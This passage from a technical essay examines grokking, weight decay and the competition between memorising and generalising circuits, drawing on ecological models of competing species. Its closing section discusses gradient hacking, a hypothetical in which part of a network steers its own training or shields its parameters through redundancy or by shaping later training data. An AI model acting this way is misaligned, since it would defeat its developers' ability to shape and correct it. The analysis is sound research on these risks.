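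In effect, this optimiser decays neurons with small gradients more strongly. AdamW decays every neuron at the same rate, and in networks trained with it the concentration largely disappeared. Participation was 0.91, or 0.96 with equalised gradients. However, the AdamW networks also had a decay strength of 1 instead of 0.001, because they didn't grok within 20,000 passes at the lower strengths tested, and they trained for 80,000 passes instead of 20,000. In a transformer closely modelled on the one that Nanda and colleagues studied, participation was already about 0.96 without any intervention. A similar difference between optimisers appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters, again with different decay strengths. With the first optimiser, 24% of the units in the neuron layers were almost unused, compared with 0.9% with AdamW.

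The study examines which neurons implement the general solution, not what removes the memorising circuit. In the modular addition experiments, networks with concentrated circuits and networks with evenly spread circuits used the same trigonometric algorithm. The results are evidence against a limited supply of norm for neurons, but the experiments didn't test how a network divides its norm between memorising and generalising.

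The growth equations above are an idealisation of AdamW, which most grokking experiments use. AdamW rescales gradients, so its updates hardly change if the gradients on all the parameters slowly fall by half. A smaller $g$ therefore need not weaken the memorising circuit as it does under plain gradient descent. For the circuit to weaken, its gradients would also have to become less consistent from step to step, or other circuits that share its parameters would have to pull those parameters in a different direction.

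The size of the gradient matters again once it falls below the constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator. In a transformer with 4,096 neurons in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where $\epsilon$ was $10^{-8}$, typical gradients fell below it after about 20,000 passes through the data. From then on, smaller gradients meant smaller updates, and weight decay outweighed the updates to neurons with weak gradients, even under AdamW. Participation ended at 0.61. Adjusting $\epsilon$ for each neuron to compensate for differences in gradient size raised it to 0.98.

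## Whether the account holds beyond small arithmetic tasks

Varma and colleagues built the efficiency theory for circuits that get every training example right. They caution that efficiency is poorly defined when a model has many circuits and none is perfect. In a language model, for example, one circuit might handle verb endings with a squared norm of 10 while another recalls capital cities with a squared norm of 3. The theory can't rank them, because neither could reach the other's loss at any norm.

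Part of the argument survives, though. Take a circuit with its own parameters $\theta_i$, whose logits grow as the power $\kappa$ of their scale. Let $v_i$ be the rate at which the data loss falls as that circuit's logits grow in proportion, so that a 1% increase lowers the loss by $0.01\,v_i$. Enlarging the parameters by a small fraction $\epsilon$ then lowers the data loss by $\kappa v_i\epsilon$ and raises the penalty by $\alpha\|\theta_i\|^2\epsilon$. Where training with the squared penalty comes to rest, the two are equal:

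$$\|\theta_i\|^2 = \frac{\kappa\,v_i}{\alpha}.$$

A circuit's norm can settle without perfect accuracy or a rival circuit. For example, with $\kappa = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a circuit with $v_i = 0.05$ settles at a squared norm of 1. But $v_i$ depends on which errors the other circuits leave, so one can't rank circuits in advance by a fixed efficiency. The equation also assumes that circuits don't share parameters and that the model has no normalisation layers, and large language models satisfy neither condition.

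### In-context learning that fades

The best-studied case between modular addition and language is in-context learning, in which a model answers using examples in its input instead of recalling the answer from its parameters (in-weights learning).

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on a task that a model can solve in two ways. (This is a different Singh from the one behind the teacher experiments.) The input is a series of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Three of the eight belong to the same class as the ninth, so the model can copy their label. Each class keeps its label throughout training, so the model can memorise it instead. To see which strategy a model uses, the researchers replaced the labels in the input with 0 and 1, which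 makes the memorised labels useless.

In-context learning appeared first, then slowly faded as training loss continued to fall. This is roughly grokking in reverse, since the model loses the more general solution. An L2 penalty on the weights stopped the fading for as long as the experiments ran. The researchers inferred from this that the in-context circuit has the lower norm, but they didn't measure either circuit's norm.

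Even if the in-context circuit is more efficient, training without a weight penalty doesn't favour it as the margin theorems for simpler networks would suggest, probably because the two strategies reach different losses. Attention puts some weight on irrelevant examples, and Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that this imperfect matching gives in-weights learning the advantage late in training. If so, Verma's comparison of candidate networks with different data losses fits the results better than the original efficiency theory. That comparison also allows for a penalty too strong for either strategy, consistent with what happened above 0.0001, where in-context learning faded again while in-weights accuracy stayed near zero.

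They also applied weight decay to one part of the model at a time. Decay on the feed-forward layers or on the image encoder made in-context learning last longer, but decay on the attention layers alone did not. This makes sense if memorised labels sit mostly in the feed-forward layers. The result is weak evidence about which strategy needs less norm overall, because penalising only the parts that memorise would help in-context learning even if it needed more norm.

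Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, give an explicit model of such a case. An attention head learns in context by copying a label from the input, a feed-forward network memorises labels, and their logits add. While the head is weak, it learns at a rate proportional to the feed-forward network's average remaining error. Memorising therefore slows in-context learning without taking any resource from it. If memorising finishes first, in-context learning never appears.

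Whether the model memorises or learns in context depends on which circuit learns faster. With 100 examples in the input, the model switched from memorising to in-context learning at around 10,000 distinct items. The feed-forward network could have memorised more than that, but it would have taken too long. Weight decay was only $10^{-10}$ in these runs, so parameter norm can hardly have determined the result.

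Norm does matter for whether in-context learning lasts. Let $w$ be the strength of the attention head's contribution to the logit and $\lambda$ the penalty on it. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is approximately

$$c\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

where $c$ falls as the feed-forward network memorises more. The minimum is at $we^w = c/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the head settles at $w \approx 5.2$ when $c = 1$, at 0.57 when $c = 0.001$, and at about 0.01 when $c = 0.00001$. As in cleanup, decay removes a circuit after another has taken over its work. Here it removes the general one.

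Weight decay has different effects in this model and in the 2023 experiments. In the model, in-context learning fades only if weight decay penalises the attention head more heavily than the feed-forward network. In the experiments, it faded without any penalty, and a penalty on all the weights preserved it. Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge that a single penalty's effects on different circuits are hard to separate in more complex models. The safest conclusion is that weight decay can favour either strategy, depending on which weights it shrinks and what each strategy contributes to the loss.

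### Strategies that share a layer

Later work from the first group complicates the idea of two competing strategies. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer, attention-only transformer whose input contained two labelled characters. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The model uses its memory to identify which of the two labels belongs to the new character, then copies that label from the input. If the right label is missing from the input, the model almost always fails.

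Both strategies use the same second layer, which copies a label to the output. They differ in the first layer, where attention heads attend to the preceding character during in-context learning and to the label itself later. When the researchers combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier checkpoints, the combined model behaved much like the original at each stage after the initial plateau.

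The sharing helps in-context learning get started. A new network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly when its second layer was fixed at the final weights from the ordinary run. Second layers from a run in which in-context learning had never been possible also worked, but only if they came from the middle of that run. In-context learning therefore emerges more easily when the strategy that will replace it is also available.

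Their mathematical model represents the two first-layer mechanisms by vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ and the shared second layer by two further vectors. It includes the competition explicitly, as a term proportional to

$$\|\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{d}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{a}\|^2\,\|\mathbf{d}\|^2.$$

This term multiplies the norms of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, so doubling $\mathbf{d}$ quadruples the penalty on $\mathbf{a}$. Weight decay never does this, because it adds the penalties for each vector separately. The term represents the first layer having to choose between two attention patterns, not a limited supply of norm. The training recipe for the transformer itself lists the Adam optimiser and no weight decay.

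The model also predicts that in-context learning should last if it can reach as low a loss as the mechanism it competes with. To test this, the researchers made the matching character in the input identical to the query character, so that attention could find it easily. With the weight decay penalty unchanged, in-context learning then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This supports the explanation that in-context learning normally fades because it ends at a higher loss.

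### A gate between circuits

In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-weight and an in-context predictor. They also report similar behaviour when fine-tuning a large language model.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use a gate to explain which circuit forms. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, which are ten-state random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The model can identify which chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which is the only one of the two methods that works on a new chain.

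If circuits $a$ and $b$ assign probabilities $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ to the state that actually comes next, the model's prediction is approximately

$$\pi = \vartheta\,\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\pi_b.$$

Gradient descent raises $\vartheta$ when $\pi_a$ is larger than $\pi_b$, so the gate moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gate also scales the gradient each circuit receives, so at $\vartheta = 0.9$, circuit $a$ gets nine times the weighting of circuit $b$. A small early lead can therefore become permanent, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

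With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised, and with more it formed the general circuit first. Slowing the learning of the general circuit roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain raised it about tenfold. These interventions are good evidence that the order in which the circuits form decides the outcome, but weaker evidence for a gate, because circuits whose logits simply add, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model, would also respond to a change in learning speed.

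A network that forms the general circuit first may still memorise later, because storing the exact chains allows a lower training loss. This later memorisation took longer as the number of chains grew, and extrapolation suggests that it would never happen above roughly 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this second limit to how many chains the network can represent and decode. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the limit rose with the size of the vector that identifies the chain and with the depth of the layers that read it.

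Their explanation doesn't involve parameter norm at either threshold. The gate instead divides influence over the prediction between the two circuits. The two shares always add up to 1, so one circuit can gain only what the other loses.

### When a network needs both

In standard grokking, the memorising circuit becomes redundant because the rule gives every training answer, which is no longer true when some labels are wrong. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with some answers replaced by random wrong ones. At the highest noise level, 80%, only about 1,280 of the 6,384 training answers were still correct.

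Large networks fitted the wrong training answers and did poorly on new sums, but they had also learned the rule. Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into their strongest frequency and the rest. A network built from only the strongest frequencies had near-perfect test accuracy, even with 80% noise. A network built from the rest still gave many of the wrong training answers and did poorly on new sums.

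Both parts survive under weight decay because both reduce the data loss. The rule cannot produce the wrong labels, so the gradient for memorising them remains once the rule is in place. With stronger decay, a network had to be larger to fit the wrong labels, as one would expect if memorising each label requires additional norm and lowers the total loss only when the penalty is low enough. This coexistence differs from the kind that Theorem D.4 allows for $\kappa < 2$, where the memorising circuit is redundant but adds little to the penalty at low strength.

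The rule and the exceptions occupy the same neurons, and splitting the network by neuron recovered less of the rule than splitting it by frequency. Different frequencies are perpendicular, so the cross term that makes shared norm hard to divide is zero, and the squared norms of the two parts add up exactly to the total. The outputs of the two parts don't add up in this way, because ReLU applied to a sum is not the sum of two ReLUs. One could therefore track how norm divides between the rule and the exceptions in these networks, but could not assign every logit to one or the other.

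Models sometimes need to memorise as well as generalise. A language model should learn the rule for forming the past tense and also that the past tense of "go" is "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) score a model on both applying a rule to new inputs and recalling facts from training. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are facts with random labels of $+1$ or $-1$, and the rest follow a linear rule. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, about 10% of the labels contradict the rule, since half of the random ones agree with it by chance.

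The theory covers models that learn weights on fixed features, with a penalty on the squared norm of those weights. Because one penalty acts on everything the model has learned, a positive penalty can improve accuracy on the rule while making recall of the facts worse. Only some choices of features allow a single model to reach the best possible accuracy on the rule and also recall every fact. In an experiment with photographs, deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off.

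### Weight decay in language model pretraining

Unlike most of these networks, language models have normalisation layers throughout. If a weight matrix $W$ affects the output only through such a layer, doubling $W$ leaves the output unchanged. In the balance at the start of this section, $\kappa$ is then zero, so enlarging $W$ does not lower the loss, and the penalty alone would shrink $W$ indefinitely.

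The updates themselves prevent that. Since changing the length of $W$ doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to $W$, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector slightly longer. If AdamW's updates are also roughly perpendicular and have length $\eta u$, the lengthening balances the decay when

$$\|W\|^2 \approx \frac{\eta u^2}{2\alpha}.$$

Each step then turns $W$ by an angle of about $\eta u/\|W\| = \sqrt{2\eta\alpha}$, which is about 0.44 degrees with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1. Doubling the decay reduces the norm of $W$ and increases the angle by 41%, but doesn't change the function the network computes at any given direction of $W$. Weight decay here mainly sets how fast the weights turn, which is the effective learning rate that Lyle and colleagues emphasised in 2025. This also fits the clamp study, in which networks with layer normalisation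 had no consistent total norm at grokking.

A real transformer is only partly like this. Its layers add their outputs to a running sum, and the normalisation applies to that sum. Scaling the whole sum has no effect, but scaling one circuit's output changes how much the others contribute. Suppose two circuits add perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4. The sum has length 5, so after normalisation to length 1 their contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. If the second vector doubles in length, the first circuit's contribution falls to 0.35, although its weights haven't changed. The architecture therefore imposes a limit on the total size of the activations, which the circuits share even without weight decay. The weights after the final normalisation still affect the size of the logits, so decay on those weights continues to limit confidence.

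Decay is also slow in pretraining. At the settings above, a parameter that gets no gradient takes about 23,000 steps to halve, compared with 700 in the standard grokking experiment. Over 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, it would shrink to about a twentieth of its size. Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which slows decay further. An unused circuit could therefore survive much of pretraining because decay hasn't had time to remove it.

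Making few passes over the data also weakens the reason to memorise. If a model sees each document once, storing its exact wording doesn't lower the loss on the next one. But individual facts still recur across documents. The 2023 in-context learning experiments illustrate the difference. They drew up to 1.6 billion sequences from about $10^{27}$ possible ones, so they would almost never have repeated a sequence. However, they used only 32,000 images, so each was the one to label about 50,000 times on average, and the models memorised labels. For a language model, the number of examples in the efficiency argument would therefore have to reflect how often each fact or pattern recurs, as the pretraining result in *Natural Ungrokking* also suggests.

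Singh, Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that language models trained with weight decay perform better, but only late in training. They speculate that in-context learning would otherwise fade at that stage. A change in the effective learning rate could also produce a late benefit, and comparing models trained with and without weight decay doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

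No study appears to have measured whether one circuit loses parameter norm as another gains it in a large language model. The closest results come from much smaller models. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, for example, counts nearly unused units, which shows where the optimiser concentrates weight but doesn't identify the circuits involved. A direct test would need two known circuits that contribute to the same prediction, a way to divide their shared parameters, and training runs that differ in weight decay but match in effective learning rate. Researchers could then check whether one circuit's norm falls as the other's rises, and whether the sum stays roughly constant.

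## Whether this counts as competition among parts

People use "competition" to mean at least three things. One is suppression, where the growth of one part slows the growth of another, as when young pines shade each other. Another is selection, where the parts differ in a property that predicts which will persist. A sieve selects gravel by size, though no stone affects whether another falls through. The third is gain at the expense of the whole, as when a tumour grows and harms the body. Memorising and generalising circuits could compete in any one of these senses without competing in the others.

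### Depletion and interference

Ecologists distinguish two ways one species can suppress another. It can deplete something the other needs, as when a tall tree takes light that would otherwise reach the seedlings below. It can also interfere directly, as when lions chase leopards off a carcass, which they could do even if there were enough meat for both.

Circuits suppress each other mainly by depleting the remaining error. In the growth equation for $\kappa = 2$, other circuits affect a circuit's growth only through $g$, which is how much the data loss would still fall for each extra unit of weight.

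Direct interference between circuits requires a more specific structure. In the gate model of Gibson and colleagues, increasing one circuit's share reduces the gradient that reaches the other. Two circuits also interfere directly when they store conflicting values in the same weights.

The best evidence of suppression comes from experiments that change one circuit's growth and measure the effect on the other. For example, when Gibson and colleagues sped up memorisation, the general circuit needed far more chains to form first. For modular addition, one could adapt the removal experiment from ecology by deleting the trigonometric circuit during cleanup, keeping it out, and checking whether the memorising circuit stops declining. The theory predicts that the memorising circuit would recover.

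### Competition that minimises one function

The strongest argument for describing one circuit's replacement of another as competition comes from ecology. Mac Arthur (1969), in *Species Packing, and What Competition Minimizes*, showed that species competing for renewable resources obey equations equivalent to the conditions for minimising a single quadratic function. He wasn't writing about networks, but his result suggests that circuits can compete even if training only ever lowers one total loss.

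Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, restate his model. Let $N_i$ be the population of species $i$, $R_k$ the amount of resource $k$, $a_{ik}$ the rate at which species $i$ finds that resource, and $m_i$ the intake it needs to maintain its numbers. If every resource has the same food value, then

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = e_iN_i\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}R_k - m_i\Big),$$

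where $e_i$ is a positive constant. No species appears in another's equation, but each lowers the resources that the others need. Suppose that each resource has a natural growth rate of 1, would settle at $K_k$ if nothing ate it, and adjusts quickly to the current populations. Its amount is then $R_k = K_k(1 - \sum_j a_{jk}N_j)$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = -e_iN_i\frac{\partial Q}{\partial N_i}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k K_k\Big(1-\sum_j a_{jk}N_j\Big)^2 + \sum_j m_jN_j.$$

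The first part of $Q$ measures how much of the resources the species leave uneaten, and the second is their total upkeep. (Marsland and colleagues point out that the first sum must leave out resources that the species have eaten to extinction, which Mac Arthur seems to have missed.)

Their example has two species and two resources, with $K$ = 4.8 and 2.85 and an upkeep of 1 for each species. Species A finds the resources at rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and species B at 0.4 and 0.6. Solving the equations for these values shows that A alone settles at a population of 1.55. If B then arrives, A falls to 0.39 and B rises to 1.15. Species A loses three quarters of its population to a competitor, while $Q$ drops from 2.08 to 1.88.

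In this model $Q$ is convex, so there is only one stable equilibrium, as *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) notes. Such a result can also hold when the species change. *Community-level cohesion without cooperation* (2015) finds a different function for a model in which species gain and lose the ability to use particular resources. That model is closer to a network, where training changes the circuits themselves.

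### Error as food and decay as upkeep

The $\kappa = 2$ model of circuits has the same form. Writing $w_i$ for a circuit's weight and $L$ for the total loss, the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -4w_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}, \qquad L = L_{\text{data}}(W) + \sum_i \frac{\alpha P_i^2}{2}\,w_i.$$

If the data loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-W)^2$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights, this is exactly MacArthur's model with one resource. The resource is the remaining error, $1 - W$, and each circuit's upkeep is $\alpha P_i^2/2$. With cross-entropy, the data loss is not quadratic, but error still corresponds to the resource and weight decay to upkeep. If training adjusts the underlying parameters in proportion, only the factor in front changes, from 4 to $4/P_i^2$.

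A penalty proportional to a circuit's strength also arises outside this model. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* proves that when a network multiplies two matrices together, as attention layers do, an L2 penalty on both has the same effect at a local minimum as a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product, which adds up the product's strengths along its separate directions. The reason is easiest to see with single numbers. If $ab$ must equal $w$, the smallest possible value of $a^2 + b^2$ is $2|w|$, so doubling the strength of the product doubles the penalty.

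When species compete for a single resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. Ecologists use $R^*$ for the lowest resource level at which a species can maintain its population. For a circuit, the corresponding level is the value of $g$ at which it stops growing, $\alpha P_i^2/2$, which is lower for the generalising circuit.

Two species can coexist if each depends on a resource the other uses less. In Liu and Lu's noisy networks, false labels were such a resource for the memorising part.

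Not every ecological interaction fits this picture. According to Marsland and colleagues, a function like $Q$ exists if the interactions are symmetric, meaning that, on some scale for measuring the populations, a change in A affects B's growth as much as the same change in B affects A's. Predators and prey don't satisfy this condition, because more prey makes predators grow faster while more predators make prey grow slower. Parameters under plain gradient descent on a fixed loss always satisfy it, because $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$ doesn't depend on the order of differentiation. So if two circuits' strengths are the quantities that training adjusts, they can suppress each other or help each other, but one can't suppress the other while being helped by it. Ding and colleagues' analogy between frequencies and species therefore works better with competitors than with the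 predator–prey equations they started from.

MacArthur's result shows that the same equations can describe both a competition and a single penalty, so the two do not conflict. It does not support the idea of a norm budget, though, because the resource in this version is error, not parameter norm.

### Selection with and without rivals

Selection is the easiest sense of competition to satisfy, because many properties, including initial signal, alignment and efficiency, predict which parts of a network persist. Rivalry also requires that a part's survival depend on which other parts are present, which is not true of stones in a sieve. The memorising circuit in the $\kappa = 2$ model meets this requirement, since it settles at a weight of 9.3 by itself and disappears when a more efficient circuit is available. The frequencies inside a single neuron in the early dynamics of He and colleagues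 do not, because the equation for each frequency contains no terms for the others.

The property that predicts a circuit's success can also change during training, from being easy to find to being efficient. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss grokking as a competition between large and small circuits. Dmitry thinks this is largely correct for modular addition. On his account, training easily finds a circuit that memorises one example because it needs effectively one weight. The generalising circuit is more efficient in the end but contributes less to the gradient at first.

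Kaarel raises a more basic doubt about how to think of several circuits in one network as independent, each adding to the logits separately. If there are many equally good ways to divide a network into circuits, one division may show one circuit suppressing another, while a different division shows a single circuit changing. The doubt applies even to modular addition, where researchers define the memorising circuit only as whatever is left over.

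### Gaining while the whole does worse

Some genes spread even though they harm the organisms that carry them. A carrier normally passes each copy of a gene to half of its offspring. Suppose a rare variant reaches 90% of a carrier's offspring, but carriers have 20% fewer offspring. In a population of constant size, where individuals have two offspring on average, a carrier has 1.6 and passes the variant to 1.44 of them. The variant becomes 44% more common each generation, while the average number of offspring falls.

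Gradient descent on the total loss doesn't allow this. With small steps, each parameter moves against its own slope, so the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = -\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

Every term is zero or negative, so however the parameters are grouped into circuits, no circuit's movement, including its growth, raises the total loss.

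*Genes did misalignment first* describes natural selection as the unequal reproductive success of different genotypes, with no estimate of which change would help. Gradient descent, by contrast, estimates a slope for each parameter.

Circuits could still compete under this constraint, because Mac Arthur's species compete and can't raise $Q$ either. The constraint rules out only gains that raise the total loss. A circuit can still persist at the network's expense in a weaker sense. For $\kappa > 2$, an established memorising circuit can keep a more efficient one from growing, so the loss never rises but stops falling at a higher value than the network could have reached.

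The guarantee also depends on small steps. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}hx^2$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta h$. With $\eta h = 3$, a step takes $x$ from 1 to −2 and quadruples the loss. Something similar may happen during the loss spikes that Thilak and colleagues observed. Small steps may also change which solution a network finds. In Dmitry's experiments with Nina Rimsky, reducing the learning rate made networks more likely to get stuck memorising, even when they trained for correspondingly longer.

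AdamW doesn't give this guarantee even with very small steps. Suppose a parameter has size 0.01, the decay strength is 1, and a steady data gradient of size 0.001 pushes the parameter upward. Raising the parameter slightly adds ten times as much to the squared penalty as it removes from the data loss, so the parameter would shrink under plain gradient descent. Under AdamW it grows, because AdamW rescales the steady gradient to about 1, far more than the decay of 0.01. A circuit in a network trained with AdamW could therefore grow while the total loss, as the theorems define it, rises.

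### What "the whole" means

Whether a part gains at the whole's expense depends on how one measures the whole. In the two-species example, B's arrival lowers $Q$, but it also lowers the total number of animals from 1.55 to 1.54. Someone who measured the community by total numbers would say that B gained while the community did worse.

A network's total loss can fall while its data loss rises. In the $\kappa = 2$ model with 113 answers, suppose a memorising circuit starts with a weight of 12. Its total loss is 0.121, of which 0.0007 is data loss. Reducing the weight to 10 raises the data loss to 0.005 but lowers the total to 0.105.

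Ungrokking is a starker case. If the efficiency theory is right about its cause, the memorising circuit's growth on the reduced training set lowers the total loss. Yet as that circuit grows, the network as a whole becomes much less accurate on new sums.

Comparing this to the harmful gene would be misleading, however, because the unseen sums don't count in training at all. A carrier's lost offspring do count against the gene in natural selection, and the gene spreads despite them. The memorising circuit gains because it lowers the total loss on the remaining examples, so the conflict is between that loss and what the researchers wanted the network to do.

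### Whether a circuit could protect itself from decay

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical case in which part of a network steers its own training towards an aim other than lowering the loss. The forum debate about it is relevant here because such a part would have to keep its parameters even where they did nothing to reduce the loss.

*Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) makes the strongest argument that this can't happen. Gradient descent updates all parameters at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. If a subnetwork makes the output worse, training weakens its inputs, internal workings and outputs simultaneously, so no connected part can shield itself. The essay lists exceptions in practice, such as regions where the loss is so flat that a harmful circuit could last for an entire training run. Another is averaging over batches, since a circuit might raise the loss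 on some examples and lower it on others so that the updates cancel.

The essay doesn't discuss weight decay, but decay makes a circuit less likely to survive in either of these hiding places. A circuit that avoids gradients also loses the gradient that would maintain its parameters, so they decay even where the loss is flat. For this reason, one participant in the wider debate described weight decay as "use it or lose it". Decay is a weaker safeguard in language model pretraining, where it is slow.

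Redundancy is another proposed defence. A commenter on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggests that if two copies of a mechanism each suffice alone, changing any single weight won't alter the output, so the gradient on both copies should be close to zero. The commenter adds the condition "if we ignore regularization".

One reply is that this fails even without regularisation. Let $C(f_1, f_2)$ be the output when the copies compute $f_1$ and $f_2$. If it has no slope in either direction whenever the copies agree, then

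$$\frac{d}{dx}\,C(x,x) = \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_1} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_2} = 0,$$

so the output is the same whatever value they agree on, and they control nothing. A commenter objected that the copies could still matter where they disagree. The proof also requires a zero slope at every value on which they agree, while a circuit needs protection only at its current value. For example, if the output is the smaller of 1 and $f_1 + f_2$, and both copies produce 1, small changes to either have no effect.

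Weight decay removes that kind of protection. If each copy is a single weight, both shrink from 1 to 0.5. Below 0.5, their sum is less than 1 and the output starts to depend on them. If the output lowers the data loss, a gradient returns and keeps them near 0.5, with no redundancy left. Otherwise they continue to decay.

A complete backup doubles a circuit's squared norm, but two copies that each supply half the logits can need less. Their combined squared norm is $2^{1-2/\kappa}$ times that of a single full-strength copy, which is half as much for $\kappa = 1$, the same for $\kappa = 2$ and 41% more for $\kappa = 4$. Splitting the logits this way offers no protection, though, because the output depends on both copies and each gets a gradient.

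The strongest argument on the other side is that a circuit doesn't have to be hidden to persist if it is useful. Weight decay doesn't eliminate parameters that lower the data loss enough to balance it, whatever else those parameters do. Several participants in the debate therefore worried most about an unwanted behaviour that depends on the same parameters as a useful skill. Weights that serve only the unwanted behaviour would decay, but the shared ones would remain. The shared weights would persist because they help reduce the total loss, so this doesn't show that a part can gain while raising that loss.

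All of this assumes that the network's outputs don't affect its future training data. *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* limits its argument to that case. In reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect its later training data, a circuit could in principle change the data so that later gradients strengthened it. The loss would no longer be a fixed function, and neither Mac Arthur's result nor the guarantee that the loss falls would apply.
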